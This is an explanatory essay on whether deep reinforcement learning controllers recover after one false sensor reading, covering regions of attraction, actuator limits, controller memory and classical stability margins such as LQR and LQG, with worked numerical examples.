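# Whether deep reinforcement learning controllers recover from a single false observation, and what a guarantee of recovery requires

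## Control loops, learned policies and what recovery means

A feedback controller measures a system, acts on it, and measures again. Engineers have traditionally derived the rule that turns measurements into actions from a mathematical model of the system. Reinforcement learning instead finds the rule by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts the rule to increase the reward. When the rule is a deep neural network, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. Controllers trained this way can balance poles and make simulated robots walk and run. Researchers hope to use them on real machines, whose sensors are sometimes wrong.

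Suppose a sensor on a walking robot gives a wrong joint angle for one time step and then works perfectly. The controller acts on the wrong angle, so the robot ends up slightly away from where it would have been. The loop of measuring and acting may then cancel this deviation, maintain it or amplify it. Which of these happens depends on the robot and the controller, and whether it counts as recovery depends heavily on how recovery is defined.

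### The closed loop

Two equations describe the arrangement, one time step after another:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),  u(t) = π(o(t))

Here x(t) is the *state* at step t, meaning all the numbers (for a robot, positions and velocities) needed to predict what happens next. The *observation* o(t) is the sensor readings, the *action* u(t) is usually motor commands, and f stands for the physics. The *policy* π is the trained function from observations to actions. The system and its controller act on each other and form the *closed loop*. If neither f nor π involves chance, the present state determines everything that happens afterwards.

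*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely used set of simulated tasks. In its cart-pole tasks, a motor pushes a cart along a line, and a pole hinged to the cart has to stay upright. The state has four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and the action has one. The Suite's walker is a two-legged figure confined to a vertical plane. Its state has 18 numbers, its action has six, and its observation has 24. Each number in an action must lie between −1 and 1, which limits how strongly the controller can push.

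Rewards in these tasks range from 0 to 1 per step. The walker earns them for keeping its torso upright and high enough and, in the walking and running tasks, for forward speed. An *episode* is one run from a starting state. It lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible score is 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), a later paper on the same software, describes any score below 800 as clearly sub-optimal. No state ends an episode early, even if the walker falls over and stays down.

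Training maximises a weighted version of that total, r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, in which the *discount factor* γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward five hundred steps away for less than 1 per cent. The sum counts only reward from the robot's current position onward, with no term for getting back to where the robot would have been.

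Four training algorithms come up again and again in work on these tasks:

- Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, maximises reward plus the randomness of the actions, and reuses stored experience.
- TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two estimators of future reward, uses the lower of the two estimates, and updates the policy less often than the estimators.
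- Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips its objective so that no single update gains anything by moving the policy far from the previous version.
- Dreamer V3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on trajectories that the model predicts.

The two equations do not quite fit Dreamer V3, because it has a memory. The other three, in their usual form, compute each action from the current observation alone. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the memory as a deterministic recurrent part and a random part, each depending on earlier memory and earlier actions. The state of Dreamer V3's closed loop therefore includes the memory as well as the body, and a false reading can still affect the memory after the sensor is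 correct again.

### Equilibria, cycles and regions of attraction

An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop maps to itself. For the cart-pole, the equilibrium of interest has the pole upright and the cart at rest in the middle of the track. Without control, the smallest lean grows until the pole falls, but a good balancing policy brings the system back to this equilibrium from nearby states.

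The *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the closed loop returns to its target behaviour. It usually doesn't cover every state, because motors are limited. *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller*, by Gross, Maywald and colleagues, studied a pendulum with limited torque under a standard linear controller. Controllers of that type usually work only near the target, and a failure outside the region can put the system in a state from which it cannot recover. A University of British Columbia thesis, *Nonlinear dynamics of the inverted pendulum under linear-feedback stabilization* (1991), mapped one such region in all four dimensions and found highly irregular, possibly fractal edges, even though a linear controller is far simpler than a neural network. But a region can also be large. The Suite's swing-up task starts with the pole hanging down, so a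 policy that solves it has to be able to recover from there too.

A walking robot's target is a *repeating cycle* of states that it runs through once per stride, since its only equilibrium is standing still. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) describes the usual way to analyze such a cycle, which is to record the state once per stride, when a chosen foot lands, and study how each snapshot determines the next. In a steady gait, each snapshot is the same as the last, so the gait can be studied as a fixed point of the map from one snapshot to the next.

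The simplest walking model makes this concrete. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, analyses a wheel with spokes but no rim, which rolls down a slope from spoke to spoke as if each were a leg. It has no motor and no sensors, only gravity and the energy it loses at each impact. Write v(n) for the square of its rotation speed just after the n-th footfall. Tedrake's equations then give

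v(n+1) = cos²(2α) · (v(n) + c)

where 2α is the angle between neighbouring spokes and c depends on gravity, leg length and slope. With eight spokes the cosine term is exactly one half, and the steady gait has v = c. Now give the wheel a push that raises v by 20 per cent. At the next footfall the excess is 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and after seven footfalls it is under 0.2 per cent. The gait has come back.

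A push the other way can stop the wheel. If v drops below a threshold, the wheel lacks the energy to carry its weight over the next spoke, so it rocks backwards and eventually stands still. On a moderate slope, rolling and standing each have a region of attraction, and a single disturbance can move the wheel from one to the other. For the compass gait, a slightly more realistic model with two swinging legs, Tedrake finds that the walking cycle's region of attraction is only a narrow band.

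### The claim

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS, 2024), Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven Control Suite tasks and tested whether two almost identical states drift apart under the same policy. The states drifted apart in the four most complex tasks, three with the walker and one with a running "cheetah". Young and Pugeault conclude that stability cannot be guaranteed in these tasks because "the system cannot correct itself after a single inaccurate observation".

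"Correct itself" can mean at least four things, and the evidence bears on each very differently. In its plainest sense, the sentence makes a strong claim: one false observation is enough to make a trained walker fail permanently.

### Four meanings of recovery

The *displacement* at time t is the difference between the states reached by two runs of the closed loop from the same start, one with an error and one without.

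Recovery in the strictest sense means *returning to the same trajectory*, so the displacement between the runs with and without the false observation shrinks to zero. A policy that brings the cart-pole to rest at its equilibrium meets this standard easily, because both runs end in the same state.

The eight-spoked wheel fails that test even though its gait recovers. It took several steps slightly too fast after the push, and nothing in the mechanics delays it afterwards, so it stays permanently ahead of an identical wheel that wasn't pushed. This kind of recovery is a *return to the same cycle with shifted timing*, in which the distance from the present state to the nearest point of the cycle shrinks. Whether a controller should also restore the timing is partly a design choice. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, compares a controller that speeds up or slows down to keep time with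 its reference motion and one that ignores timing and corrects only departures from the path. The second requires less effort from the motors, and the reduction can be very large for a machine with fewer motors than directions of movement.

A robot may also *return to good performance by another path*. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) treats a walker as having a family of stable cycles that differ in average speed or step length. After a stumble, such a robot could settle into a different gait and still walk well. The Control Suite's rewards allow for this kind of variation. Tassa and colleagues note that their humanoid can solve its tasks in many styles, including running backwards or sideways.

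The last and by far the weakest condition is *merely staying bounded*. Joint angles, speeds and heights must stay within some finite range, which is true even of a walker lying on the floor.

These meanings don't quite form a hierarchy in which each includes the ones below it. A robot that recovers into a slightly faster gait still performs well, but the distance between it and where it would have been grows without limit. For a walker, it is more sensible to ignore distance travelled when asking about boundedness, and perhaps also when asking about return to the trajectory. The task rewards the walker for moving forward, regardless of its position on the track.

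The walker also shows how much the meanings of recovery can differ for a single trained controller. Young and Pugeault's Dreamer V3 policies averaged 948.6 out of 1,000 on the walking task, which is good walking by the Suite's standard. The same policies had a maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two almost identical trajectories separate, of 0.16. A negative exponent would mean that neighbouring trajectories converge, and a stable cycle would give zero, since a shift in timing neither grows nor fades. A positive exponent means that a tiny displacement typically grows until the two walks are unrelated in detail, which rules out a return to the same trajectory or the same cycle.

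Yet both walks are good on average. The scored episodes began from many different states and presumably never settled onto a common path, but the policies still collected nearly full reward. So this controller passes the performance test but fails the trajectory test. It passes only on average, though. Young and Pugeault found that some very small displacements reduced a SAC walker's total reward by a large fraction.

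### False readings, pushes and noise

The claim is about an inaccurate observation, which is different from a displaced robot. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalize the difference in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, an adversary replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), but only in the input to the policy. The policy picks an action suited to ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. They give the example of a car with a GPS error, which plans a route from the wrong location and may drive into a wall.

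A push moves the robot's true state, and the next reading correctly shows where the robot is, so the policy can respond at once to the actual situation. A false reading does nothing to the robot until the policy responds to it, and that response does the damage. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) tested the two separately on a cart-pole in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They injected disturbances separately into the observations, the actions and, as taps on the top of the pole, the dynamics. The same policies coped very differently depending on where the disturbance was injected.

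Glossop and colleagues also varied how long a disturbance lasts, from an impulse two steps wide to random noise at every step. A loop can be good at removing a single error and still never be free of error if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a displacement e shrinks by a tenth at each step. A single error falls below 1 per cent of its original size after 44 steps. If instead a fresh random error with standard deviation σ arrives at every step, then e(t+1) = 0.9e(t) + w(t), and the displacement settles at a standard deviation of about 2.3σ, because new errors arrive before the old ones have died away. Conversely, a policy may score well under continual noise without converging to anything. Young and Pugeault also ran a test with noise added to every observation, but its scores can't be used to determine what one isolated error would have done.

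They base the sentence about a single inaccurate observation on the exponents, which they obtained by shifting the state by 10⁻⁴ and letting the policy see the shifted state correctly. In the terms used here, that is a very small push. The same argument covers a false reading only if the wrong observation changes the action and the changed action moves the state in a direction in which displacements grow.

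## How one false reading passes through the loop

A false reading does damage through the policy's response, so the first step is to calculate how wrong that response is. If the error is small, basic calculus is enough.

### From the sensor to the state

If a policy without memory reads the state directly and its reading at step t is x(t) + δ instead of x(t), it outputs π(x(t) + δ). For small δ, this differs from the correct action by about Kδ, where K is the slope of the policy at x(t), a table of how much each number in the action changes per unit change in each observed number. The wrong action displaces the next state by about BKδ, where B is the slope of f with respect to the action. The wrong action is the only source of this displacement, because the false reading does not change the true state at step t.

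At step t+1 the sensor works again, and the policy receives a correct reading of a state that is slightly off. Call the displacement e. The physics alone would turn it into Ae, where A is the slope of f with respect to the state, and the policy's response adds BKe. So the next displacement is (A + BK)e, and the same rule applies at every later step. The slopes change as the loop moves through different states, which gives, after n steps,

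e(t+n) ≈ D(t+n−1) ··· D(t+2) D(t+1) · BKδ,  with D(s) = A(s) + B(s)K(s)

The false reading appears once, at the right-hand end of the expression. The terms to its left describe the loop's ordinary response to a displaced state. So for a policy without memory, one small false reading has the same later effect as displacing the state by BKδ.

That push can only point in directions that the motors can produce in a single step, and the walker's action has six numbers while its state has 18. The push will still nearly always have some component in a direction in which displacements grow, because missing all such directions would take a coincidence. The chaos argument of Young and Pugeault requires this component. But there is no push where K is zero, as happens when an actuator is at its limit.

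In a mechanical system, the error also takes time to show in the motion. MIT's *6.3100*, a course on control design, traces sensor noise through a loop that controls an angle. The controller multiplies the noise by a gain K, and the resulting command passes through three integrations, each of which smooths it, before it reaches the angle. A jump in the command therefore becomes a gradual drift in the angle.

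What happens next depends on the product of the D's. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, derived the same product for a linear system whose controller keeps changing. If D never changes, the test is simple. Displacements die out if and only if every eigenvalue of D (the factor by which it stretches displacements in certain special directions) is below 1 in magnitude. If D varies, passing this test at every step isn't enough. Ng and Kim's counterexample uses two matrices, written here with a semicolon between rows:

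D(odd) = [0.9, 0; 10, 0.9],  D(even) = [0.9, 10; 0, 0.9]

Both matrices have eigenvalues of 0.9, so each is stable on its own. When the two alternate, a displacement grows more than a hundredfold every two steps. The slope of a neural network changes with the robot's posture, so a walker could in principle pass the eigenvalue test in every posture and still amplify errors over a stride.

Even on its own, the odd matrix can amplify an error before shrinking it, which its eigenvalues don't show. Over repeated steps, a displacement of 1 in the first coordinate grows to nearly 39 after nine or ten steps and takes more than 60 to fall below its original size. The loop eventually cancels the error, but too late for a machine that falls over at a displacement of 20.

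Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured this second half of the path directly on simulated robot arms. The experiment added a small error to one action, let the learned policy choose all the later ones, and compared the result with an error-free run that used the same random draws. The policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not transfer to reinforcement learning. The error's growth rate varied considerably between states of the same task, and clear shrinking was rare. When Goyal instead replayed a fixed sequence of actions after the error, so that the policy could not respond, the displacement usually grew quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On a lifting task, 70 per cent of the demonstration states counted as amplifying over eight steps, but only 21 per cent over 24 steps. A single growth rate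 can therefore be a poor summary of the whole product.

### An example with one number

The smallest useful example has one number for the state and one for the action:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),  u(t) = −0.7x(t)

Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller reduces the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. In the notation above, A is 1.2, B is 1 and K is −0.7. A single reading wrong by δ displaces the next state by −0.7δ, the one after by −0.35δ, and the third by −0.175δ. After eight steps, the displacement is less than 1 per cent of δ.

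K determines both how strongly the controller corrects the state and how much a false reading disturbs it. With K = 0, false readings would have no effect, but x would grow without limit. Stabilising this system takes a gain of more than 0.2, so part of any sensor error always reaches the state. Lowering the gain from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the initial displacement to 0.3δ, but the displacement then shrinks by only a tenth per step. By the third step, it is larger than it would be with a gain of 0.7.

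Faster instabilities require higher gains. Havre and Skogestad (1998) analyse a continuous-time system whose deviations grow as e^(10t). Every linear controller that stabilises it amplifies worst-case sensor noise at least twentyfold on the way to the actuator. If the actuator can deliver at most 1, the system cannot tolerate noise larger than 1/20. The bound applies to continuing noise, and a single false reading of that size should do less harm.

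### When the actuator reaches its limit

If the action is limited to between −1 and 1, as in the Control Suite, the controller pushes as hard as it can whenever |x| exceeds about 1.43. For x above that value, the state follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1, which leaves x = 5 unchanged. The push is stronger than the instability below 5 and weaker above it. The limit therefore shrinks the region of attraction from the whole line to |x| < 5.

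No other policy could enlarge the region of attraction, because at its edge this one already pushes inwards at full strength. *Ball on a beam* (2010) defines the controllability domain as the set of states from which some permitted sequence of actions reaches the target. Any controller's region of attraction lies inside this domain. For a ball on a tilting beam, the paper constructs a controller whose region fills the domain, as this policy's does. A trained network's region is not guaranteed to fill the domain and may be much smaller.

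*Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) describes the same shrinkage for linear controllers in electrical grids. Stein (2003) stated in a lecture that all unstable systems are only locally stable under bounded control, because even the strongest available correction cannot reverse a large enough deviation. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have the same effect. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, an experimental aircraft, small commands produced proportionate responses, but once the control surfaces reached their rate limit, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge.

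Suppose the sensor in the one-number example gets the sign wrong and reads −4 at x = 4. The controller outputs +2.8, the actuator delivers +1, and the state goes to 4.8 + 1 = 5.8 instead of 3.8. Every later reading is correct, and the controller applies the full correction of −1 at each step, but the state keeps growing, to 5.96, 6.15 and 6.38, and never returns.

So one false observation can cause permanent failure in a loop that isn't chaotic. Near its target, this system halves every displacement at each step, so it would appear highly stable in any test that used very small displacements there. The failure comes from the size of the error and the system's state when the error occurred.

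At x = 3, a reading of −3 sends the state to 4.6. It then recovers slowly, through 4.52, 4.42 and 4.31, and takes 14 steps from the false reading to get below 1, compared with four steps without the error. At first the recovery looks like instability, because the displacement between the two runs grows from 2.0 to about 3.8 over five steps before it starts to fall. While the controller pushes at full strength in both runs, K is zero, so D equals A, which is 1.2, and the controller does nothing to bring the runs together.

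A false reading can at worst cause a full push outwards, so a state x is safe from any single false reading if 1.2|x| + 1 < 5, which means |x| below 10/3. To be safe from any two in a row, the state must still be within 10/3 after the first, which requires |x| below about 1.94. Four in a row can drive the system past 5 even from x = 0, with the state moving through 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37.

The limit on the action also protects the system. At x = 4, a reading of −4,000 does no more damage than a reading of −4. Readings of 2 and 40 do no damage, because the controller pushes inwards at full strength for both. A false reading at x = 4 pushes the state out of the region of attraction only if it is below −0.29, an error of more than 4. Zhang and colleagues usually restrict their adversary to readings from "neighboring" states, for instance those within the sensor's known error. If that error were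 at most 1 in this example, no single false reading anywhere in the region of attraction could push the state out of it.

Learned robot controllers can show the same dependence on timing. *DyQ-VLA* (2026), a paper on errors from storing a robot policy's numbers at lower precision, illustrates this with two runs. Adding the same offset to an action at different steps led to recovery in one run and failure in the other. Changing only the direction of the offset could also change the outcome. These examples don't show how often either result occurs.

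### Controllers with memory

Without memory, a controller retains nothing of a false reading after acting on it. Many classical controllers do have memory, in the form of an *estimator* (or observer), a running calculation of the state that combines a prediction with the latest reading y. For the example, without the limit on the action, it could be

x̂(t+1) = 1.2x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.9(y(t) − x̂(t)),  u(t) = −0.7x̂(t)

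The last term moves the estimate x̂ by nine tenths of the gap between the reading and the estimate. With correct readings, the error in the estimate is multiplied by 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 at each step, whatever action the controller takes.

In this arrangement each action depends only on earlier readings, so a false y(t) does not affect the next state. It makes the next estimate wrong by 0.9δ, and the controller acts on that estimate one step later. This displaces the state by 0, −0.63δ, −0.504δ, −0.309δ and −0.171δ in successive steps. The peak is a little lower than without memory and comes a step later, but four steps after the false reading the displacement is more than three times what it would be without memory. The estimate still carries the error, even though every later reading has been correct.

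The state of this loop includes the memory, as with Dreamer V3. Ng and Kim do the same for a simulated Boeing 747, combining the four numbers that describe the aircraft's motion with the controller's four estimates of them. In the example, the combined state consists of x and x̂, and its matrix has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.3. Both are below 1, so any displacement still dies out.

The table gives the displacement of x, in multiples of δ, for four controllers that all apply the gain of 0.7, either to readings or to an estimate.

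| Controller | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | −0.70 | −0.35 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Average of the last two readings | −0.35 | −0.65 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Estimator with gain 0.9 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.17 |
| Estimator with gain 0.4 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.32 |

An estimator with a lower gain takes in less of the false reading but keeps it longer. Course slides from Lund University (2017) describe this trade-off. A high gain makes the estimate converge quickly but leaves it sensitive to measurement noise, while a low gain makes it converge slowly and leaves it sensitive to disturbances and modelling errors. Another Lund University lecture covers the extreme case of an estimator whose error reaches zero within a few steps. In the example, this requires a gain of 1.2, and the peak displacement rises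 to 0.84δ.

Some learned policies receive their last few observations as a stack. The controller that averages two readings is the simplest case. A stack of k readings holds a false reading for k steps, so the false reading can directly corrupt k actions. After that, the stack contains only true readings, although some of them describe states that the error had already displaced.

A recurrent network has no such cut-off, because it updates an internal memory at every step from the previous memory and the new observation. A false reading stays in the memory until later updates remove it. The estimator's designer chose how quickly this happens, but in a trained network the rate results from training and may vary from one state to the next. It could well be slow, since recurrent networks are usually chosen because they can retain information for a long time.

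Memory also weakens the protection that the action limit gave. In one example, the limit is restored, the system starts at rest with a correct estimate, the estimator gain is 0.9, and a single false reading of −200 arrives. Without memory, the state would move to 1 and return. With the estimator, the estimate is so far off that four successive actions push the state the same way, even if the estimator accounts for the limit on u. The state goes through 1, 2.2 and 3.64 to 5.22, past the edge. So the result that the system survives any single false reading when the state is below 10/3 holds only for the controller without memory. However, −200 is far outside the system's operating range of −5 to 5, and a rule that rejected such implausible readings would prevent this failure.

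Dreamer V3's memory is far larger and has a recurrent part, h, and a random part, z. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes a design in which z(t) depends on both h(t) and the current observation, and the policy chooses its action from h(t) and z(t). Unlike the estimator, Dreamer can therefore act on a false reading immediately. One step later, the reading affects h through both z and the wrong action it caused, and every later h depends on that one. In the version that Young and Pugeault trained, h has 4,096 numbers, while the state of the walker's body has 18. The body could return to where it would have been without the false reading while the memory was still displaced, and the memory could then displace the body again.

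Two features of Dreamer limit how much one reading can change this memory. Dreamer passes each number x in a vector observation through the function sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1), which turns 200 into about 5.3 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged. Also, z consists of 32 choices, each from 32 classes, so even an absurd reading can only produce some combination of the permitted classes. However, small errors affect the memory less smoothly than the derivation assumes. With the same random draws, a slightly wrong reading may leave all 32 choices unchanged, or it may change one and alter the memory abruptly.

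Memory can also help, because it lets the controller compare a suspicious reading with earlier ones. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, found that a policy with a recurrent network could be more robust when an adversary altered its observations. They measured robustness by reward under repeated interference, which doesn't show how long the effect of one false reading would last. The Dreamer policies of Young and Pugeault trained without noisy observations, so they had little opportunity to learn to discount a false one. On the cart-pole and a similarly simple task, these policies had positive exponents where SAC and TD3 had negative ones. Memory might be the reason, but the Dreamer policies also used larger networks and a fifth as many training steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory.

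### What decides the outcome

The effect of a false reading depends on how large the wrong action is, how far the system is from the edge of the region of attraction, and how the displacement grows or decays afterwards.

The size of the wrong action depends on δ, the policy's slope and the actuator's limit. It is zero if the actuator would have been at the same limit anyway. A policy with memory can take several wrong actions in a row. The distance to the edge determines whether the loop can recover. In the one-number example, a wrong push of +1 prevents recovery at x = 4, while at x = 3 the loop corrects it slowly. The product of the D's determines how the displacement then grows or decays, and temporary growth could carry the state over the edge before the displacement dies out.

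The exponents that Young and Pugeault measured describe only how quickly displacements grow or decay. If displacements grow on average, a smaller error only briefly delays the separation of the two walks. At their Dreamer walker's rate of 0.16 per step, a displacement a tenth as large delays it by about 14 steps. Almost any false reading that changes the action therefore prevents the walker from returning to the same trajectory. The exponents don't measure two other things that affect whether the walker falls: how wrong the action was, and how close the robot was to a state from which its motors could not prevent a fall.

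## What classical control guarantees after a false reading

Engineers can prove in advance that displacements will die out in some control loops. The proof starts from a model of the system, and the kind of stability it establishes determines what it implies about a false reading.

### Three kinds of stability

With the target at x = 0, this equilibrium is *asymptotically stable* if two conditions hold. First, for any chosen distance, however small, the state must stay within that distance of 0 if it starts close enough. Second, the state must converge to 0 if it starts close enough. The second condition doesn't imply the first, because a system that always converges could still move far from the target on the way, however close it started.

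Asymptotic stability sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Under the rule x(t+1) = x(t)/(1 + |x(t)|), a state that starts at 1 takes 99 steps to fall to 1/100 and another 900 to fall to 1/1,000. *Exponential stability* rules out this slowdown. It requires two constants, C and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that

|x(t)| ≤ C · ρ^t · |x(0)|

The constant C allows temporary growth. One matrix in the previous section amplified a displacement nearly 39-fold before shrinking it. That loop is exponentially stable, but its C must be about 39 or more.

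These two definitions describe a loop that nothing disturbs after the start. *Input-to-state stability* also covers the period during which a disturbance acts. Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, write out the version for sensor errors, in which the controller reads x + e instead of x. They work in continuous time, but the same two bounds make sense for a loop that runs in steps:

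largest |x(t)| ≤ the larger of σ₁(|x(0)|) and σ₂(largest |e(t)|)

long-run |x(t)| ≤ σ₃(long-run |e(t)|)

Each σ is a function that is zero at zero and increases without limit. "Long-run" means the highest level that the quantity keeps approaching, however long one waits. If e consists of one false reading δ, its long-run value is zero, so the second bound implies that the state returns to the target, however large δ is. The first bound limits how far the state can stray in the meantime.

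### One false reading in a linear loop

Every exponentially stable linear loop is input-to-state stable in this sense. In a linear loop, the slopes A, B and K from the previous section are constants, so the approximation there is exact. After n steps, the displacement is D^(n−1)BKδ, where D = A + BK. Exponential stability makes the powers of D shrink toward zero, so the displacement decays from its initial value, BKδ, however large δ is.

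In the earlier example x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with no limit on the action, the controller u = −0.7x halves the displacement at every step. If the error in the false reading is a thousand times larger, the displacement takes only ten more steps to shrink to the same size. The weaker controller u = −0.21x multiplies the displacement by 0.99 at each step, so halving it takes 69 steps. The displacement from a thousandfold larger error still dies out, but it takes nearly 690 more steps to reach the same size.

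The two loops differ far more in their *robustness margins*, which measure how much the loop itself can change before it becomes unstable. The *gain margin* is the range of factors g that can multiply the controller's action without making the loop unstable. With u = −0.7gx, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7g, which stays between −1 and 1 for g from about 0.29 to 3.14. With u = −0.21gx, the lower limit is about 0.95, so a motor 5 per cent weaker than the designer assumed would make that loop unstable.

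The *phase margin* is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a sine wave travels once round the loop and returns at its original size. (If there are several such frequencies, the smallest margin counts.) The *delay margin* is the tolerable lag expressed as time. In the table below, the delay is a whole number of steps, so with a one-step delay the controller acts on x(t−1) instead of x(t). The table also includes u = −1.2x, which cancels the state completely in one step.

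| | u = −1.2x | u = −0.7x | u = −0.21x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor applied to a displacement at each step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Tolerated gain factors | 0.17 to 1.83 | 0.29 to 3.14 | 0.95 to 10.5 |
| Phase margin | 49° | 56° | 16° |
| Tolerated extra delay, in steps | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Final state under a constant sensor bias b | −1.2b | −1.4b | −21b |

All three loops recover, but none of the margins in the table can be used to rank the controllers by speed of recovery. The controller that removes a displacement fastest can't tolerate one step of delay. The slowest has the smallest phase margin of the three but can tolerate four steps, because it reacts so gently that an old reading is nearly as useful as a new one.

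A constant sensor bias keeps the loop away from zero for as long as the bias lasts, even with comfortable margins. If the sensor always reads x + b, the loop with gain 0.7 settles where x = 1.2x − 0.7(x + b), which gives x = −1.4b. The value 1.4 is also the sum of the displacements that one false reading causes (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + …), because a constant bias amounts to a new false reading at every step. With gain 0.21, the displacements are small but last so long that they add up to 21.

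So margins and recovery from one error are separate properties, although a margin keeps the proof of recovery valid when the model is slightly wrong. The proof that the loop with gain 0.21 recovers assumes that the growth factor is exactly 1.2 and that the motor delivers what the controller commands. If the real motor is 6 per cent weak, the proof no longer applies and a false reading starts a deviation that grows. Any other small disturbance would do the same, so the fault would not be in the sensor. This could matter a great deal for a policy that trains in simulation and then runs on a real robot.

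### Optimal controllers and their margins

Some design methods guarantee good margins. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) starts from a linear model and chooses the feedback gain K that minimises the sum over time of penalties on squared deviations and squared actions. It assumes that the controller reads the whole state correctly. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* gives its margins as a gain factor from one half to infinity and a phase margin of 60 degrees, provided the cost contains no term that multiplies states by actions.

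Those figures are for continuous time. In an email reply, *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, Postlethwaite (2000) notes that a controller working from samples only approaches them as sampling becomes faster. In the one-number example, the LQR gain falls towards 0.37 as the penalty on deviations tends to zero, and the loop tolerates gain factors from about 0.55 to 6. This range falls short of the continuous-time guarantee at both ends, but it is far better than what the gain of 0.21 allows. LQR can't produce a gain of 0.21 in this example, whatever the penalties.

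On most machines, sensors don't measure the whole state. *Linear quadratic Gaussian* control (LQG), the standard extension of LQR to this case, adds an estimator of the kind described in the previous section, with a gain that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate under random noise. The controller then applies the LQR gain to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows by counterexample that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins, so LQR's robustness need not carry over even though the estimator and the LQR gain are each optimal.

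Doyle's system has two state variables, of which the sensor measures one. Let q be the weight on deviations in the cost and s the intensity of the random disturbances that the designer assumes. The optimal gains then depend on

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s)

Now suppose that the actuator is m times as strong as the estimator assumes. A necessary condition for stability is 1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or

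m < 1 + 1/(df)

With q and s both at 1,000, an actuator that is 0.09 per cent too strong violates the condition, and raising them further shrinks the tolerance towards zero. The estimator uses the assumed actuator strength to predict the effect of every action. If that assumption is slightly wrong, each strong action adds an error to the estimate, and the controller then acts on that error. Doyle also remarks that engineers had often raised these two settings because they believed this made a design less sensitive.

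### Learning controllers with poor margins

If LQG control is the best solution to a task, a reinforcement learner that does well on the task should learn a similar controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested this in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using Doyle's example converted to time steps of 0.1 seconds. The optimal controller for their version becomes unstable if the actuator's strength rises by 0.07 per cent or falls by 2 per cent, and its phase margin is 0.07 degrees.

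The loop still recovers from one false reading, but very slowly. With the gains that Venkataraman and Seiler report, an error of δ in one reading displaces the measured variable by up to about 1.8δ, peaking more than 300 steps after the error. The displacement takes over 2,500 steps, or more than four minutes, to fall below 1 per cent of δ. So a loop can be exponentially stable and still be extremely close to instability.

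Venkataraman and Seiler gave the learned policy a two-number memory and four adjustable parameters, but no built-in knowledge of the system. They started from 30,000 random settings, improved each by 100 steps of gradient ascent on the reward, and kept the best. Its reward was 8.3 per cent worse than the optimum. The loop stayed stable when actuator strength rose by up to 1.1 per cent or fell by up to 3.7 per cent, and its phase margin was a third of a degree. These margins are somewhat better than the optimal controller's, but a real machine could easily vary by more. They point out that two robots of the same type might differ enough for a policy trained on one to be unstable on the other.

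In Doyle's example, increasing the random disturbance during training makes the margins worse, because the noise enters from outside the loop and leaves the loop itself unchanged. A heavier penalty on deviations also makes them worse. Venkataraman and Seiler instead varied the loop itself by multiplying the policy's action in each training run by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b, so a policy that worked at only one actuator strength scored poorly. They tried values of b up to 0.4, with 20 repetitions each. Increasing b improved the margins but worsened performance.

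The same remedy worked on a second system, a simplified flexible aircraft. The learned policy for this system had too few parameters to represent the optimal controller, so its poor margins cannot have come from copying that controller exactly. In 25 trials without random factors, the learned loops were often but not always fragile. They tolerated simultaneous changes in gain and phase up to a gain factor that ranged from 1.013 to 1.31 across trials.

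This is good evidence that maximising reward doesn't by itself produce robust control loops, but weaker evidence about deep reinforcement learning. The policies were linear, had at most six parameters and were trained on exact gradients, which a real learner has to estimate from noisy samples. Doyle's problem also depends on hidden state variables. The Control Suite's usual observations of the walker omit little besides its horizontal position, so Young and Pugeault's walkers could have good or bad margins for different reasons.

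### Limits that no controller can avoid

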